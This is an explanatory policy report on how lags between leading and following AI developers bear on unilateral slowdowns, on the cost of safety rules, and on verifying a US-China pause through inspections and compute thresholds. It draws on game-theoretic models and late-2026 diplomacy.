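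## What does catch-up time mean for slowing down and for verifying an agreement?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers used the time for safety work. Without an agreement, how much of that time a leader can take depends on how soon its followers would catch up.

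### How long can a leader halt alone?

If the United States is six months ahead, it may seem that it can halt for six months. But a follower that relies on copying slows down once the leader stops, so the leader can halt for longer. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, for a follower that was keeping pace before the halt, the ratio depends on a single number:

catch-up time ÷ lag = −ln(1 − s) ÷ s

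Here, s is the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion just before the halt. The table gives the catch-up time, which is also the longest the leader can halt without being overtaken.

| Diffusion's share (s) | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 6.0 months | 9.0 months |
| 50% | 4.2 months | 8.3 months | 12.5 months |
| 80% | 6.0 months | 12.1 months | 18.1 months |

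These times shorten if the follower's computing power grows during the halt. The three-month column matches the public lag of December 2026, so a leader with only that advantage could halt for roughly three to six months. Unreleased models may add a few months, but probably not enough for Amodei's year or two. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks the United States could gain at most about a year alone, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

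A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer than one that halts. In Gan's model, a follower never overtakes a leader that improves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. Gan's follower makes so little progress alone that the leader can stay ahead by using only 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and equal skill, the leader would need to use about 5%.

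A leader at the minimum stays ahead but has almost no time to react to a surprise. In Gan's example, a leader that spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety always keeps a margin of at least four and a half months. The AI Futures Project suggests nearly the same split for American companies, with at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.

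The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American AI development would also slow China's, because Chinese laboratories would have less to distil or steal. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so if they race ahead, China may get their advances too. The less Chinese laboratories depend on copying, the weaker this argument is.

The benefit of a unilateral halt is uncertain too. In Gan's scenario, an unrestrained race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 12-month halt by the leader cuts that to 29% if safety research continues. But Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes its development. If the follower's programme stays dangerous after that, the halt lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

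### Do safety rules use up the lead?

Most proposed safety rules require much less than a halt. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) estimated the cost of rules that would make the largest developers publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous capabilities and report what they find. Alexander put the tests at perhaps $25 million, for a model that might cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. People at AI laboratories suggested that staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. Outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1%.

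On these figures, a tenfold American advantage in compute shrinks to about 9.8-fold. Alexander considers export controls far more important and cites projections in which large chip sales to China cut the advantage to about twofold.

The earlier formula for how many months distillation saves also converts these costs into time. A 2% increase in the cost of training sets the leader back two or three days, and a 10% increase one to two weeks. Ten rules that each added 10% would set the leader back about three to four months, which is as long as the whole public lead.

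Critics, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reply that a country only a few months ahead has no room to slow down at all. This argument has become stronger since Alexander wrote, because Alexander estimated that the tenfold compute advantage gave a lead of one to two years, and the public lag is now about three months. It is a good argument against a long halt by one country, but a weak one against tests that delay a developer by a few days. The effect of a longer delay depends on whether the rule delays release or training. A developer that must wait to release a model loses revenue but can keep working on the next one, whereas one that must wait to train loses part of its lead.

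### From breakout time to a response window

If two rivals pause AI development together, the gap between them stays the same, but each has to worry that the other will secretly resume. Nuclear negotiators have long dealt with a similar problem by estimating *breakout time*, which is how long a state would need to get enough material for a weapon after deciding to cheat. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, so that other governments could detect a violation and respond.

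Under an agreement to pause AI development, a follower's catch-up time runs from the day it secretly resumes work until it passes the leader's frozen frontier. The leader has to discover the violation within the *response window*, which is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

Gan uses this window in a game between two governments that consider a 36-month pause in capability research. Each outcome has a value for the country concerned:

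| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause.

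Monitoring makes cheating a gamble. Let w be the response window in months and m the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, in findings per month. They discover it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts, because racing is worth more to it than waiting, and the cheater gets 1.0. If the inspectors find nothing in time, the cheater gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

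3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to mw ≥ 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032, which gives inspectors a 32% chance of finding the programme in time.

Monitoring must also be worth its cost to both countries. Gan sets that cost at 27*m* for each country. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a *critical window* of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

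### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Countries that pause capability research still install chips, which they use to serve customers and to study safety. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has the same capability gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but it has more compute for the job. In Gan's example compute doubles every six months, with these results:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings per month needed | Cost of monitoring (limit 1.5) |
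|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The catch-up time reaches the critical value of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the two governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. Comparing only the two countries' best models would not reveal this change, because the gap between them stays constant throughout.

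The date moves a great deal when Gan changes one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
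| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the pause. After month 31.8, a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader is scheduled to restart.

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not predictions. They depend just as much on the catch-up time. At the public lag of December 2026, even a follower that got 80% of its progress from diffusion would catch up in about six months. That is shorter than the critical window, so by Gan's test an agreement could not start unless monitoring cost less than assumed. At half the assumed cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and the agreement could start.

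Gan also treats being overtaken at the frozen frontier as a defeat. In the same model, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited the full 36 months would still reach the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the follower's temporary lead were useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

The test for deterrence is also lenient, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government might accept only a 10% risk of successful cheating. Keeping the risk that low over a 12-month window would take 0.19 findings per month, more than three times the rate the two countries would pay for. The game also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

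### Plan A and the inspectors' job

The most detailed proposal for a pause is Plan A, a scenario the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, so it would need cheaper monitoring or a stronger deterrent. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side keeps its newest computers where the other could destroy them. A country that broke the deal would risk losing the chips it needed to benefit from cheating.

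Nuclear inspections are the usual model for checking such a deal. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors regularly measure it, check the layout of facilities and watch for material being diverted. In an AI agreement, chips would take the place of nuclear material. Inspectors would have to confirm that each side uses its declared data centres as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared ones. The second task is harder because a country can't show inspectors that no other site exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this burden of proof among the main challenges.

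Chips are the easiest part to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. Later, chips might be able to prove their location remotely.

Plan A covers specialised AI chips but not phones or home computers because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, no government could secretly recruit enough of them to train a frontier model. Training one would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and the largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

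Inspectors can't tell how chips are being used just by counting them. Plan A allows training only in audited clusters. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and serving users, won't be enough for verification. Post-training, for example, can improve a model a lot without adding much to its training compute.

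The AI Futures Project thinks that if a pause came without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. But if engineers had already developed equipment that restricts clusters to running existing models, customers could keep using those clusters during the pause.

Inspectors would also need to know what researchers are working on. Plan A requires both countries to publish all AI research, so that a company can't hide a breakthrough and gains little from making one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would instead outlaw research that leads towards AI far beyond human ability or that makes the agreement harder to verify.

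### Why compute thresholds have to fall

An agreement needs a threshold between the training runs it forbids and those it permits, and most proposals set it in FLOP. Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year. Suppose the countries begin by forbidding runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The table shows how many H100 chips could, in 90 days, reach the capability that initially required 10²⁶ FLOP, as methods improve.

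| Yearly fall in the compute needed | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,100 | 4,000 |
| 3-fold | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 10-fold | 32,000 | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |

Recent progress was closer to the bottom row. A pause in capability research should slow that progress, but some permitted work on safety or on cheaper ways to serve customers would still make training more efficient. The negotiators would therefore have to lower the threshold on a schedule or let a technical body revise it.

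A lower threshold means inspecting more data centres, including smaller ones, which raises the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, that cost stays constant and the agreement holds until month 18.9. If the cost rose by 25% in the first year, the agreement would hold only until month 12.

One critic of Plan A went further in a comment on *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario. The commenter argued that researchers who are free to publish will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres of little use. Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale experiments support that claim, but it may not stay true throughout a five-year pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, was open to restricting what researchers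 may share, but thought this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

### When openness is itself a danger

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. AI agreements can face the same problem, because inspectors who learn enough about a data centre to rule out forbidden training may also learn the owner's methods and the site's weak points. A government could reasonably refuse an inspection that its rival would use to steal a model or plan an attack.

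Gan acknowledges that the game counts only the money spent on monitoring. If the security risk added about three-quarters to that cost, no agreement could start, even with a full 12-month window. Similarly, publishing all research makes cheating harder to hide but gives the follower the leader's methods, which narrows the gap and shortens the response window.

Inspectors can reduce the problem by collecting less information. A camera at the exit of a data centre shows whether chips leave, but not what they compute. The AI Futures Project also mentions devices that monitor network traffic and mathematical proofs that a computation followed the rules. It warns that software checks good enough for a company may fail against a government, which has physical access to the machines and could tamper with their supply chain. Such tools would therefore have to be ready and tested before a pause begins.

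### Models and countries outside the agreement

No agreement can lower the capability that is already public, because nobody can recall open weights. Licences offer little protection either. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military users allegedly worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

Even criminals and governments outside the agreement would have at least the best open-weight model available when a pause began. In December 2026 that was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in hacking. A pause then would have come too late to keep hacking skills at that level from spreading, but it could have kept the minimum from rising much if the signatories also stopped publishing stronger weights. Users could have kept improving the models they had, but only as far as their own chips and skills allowed.

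If the two leaders halted, other countries with AI programmes would gain on them, just as a follower gains on a single halted leader. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which were roughly a year behind in 2026 and relied heavily on others' work, would probably need well over a year to catch up. A five-year pause would have to include such countries. The AI Futures Project also recommends acting early to limit "dark compute", meaning chips that no inspector monitors.

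### Where the talks stood in late 2026

American and Chinese officials had begun to discuss AI, but not a pause with inspections. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that another round would take place by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

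When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such a rule also doesn't limit how capable the models become.

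IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China, so that they are ready if the two governments later decide to slow down. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a more modest approach called "AI safety in parallel", in which each country manages the risks at home without a joint agreement. Neither country then has to open its data centres to the other, but each is slowing down alone and can do so only for as long as its rival's catch-up time allows.
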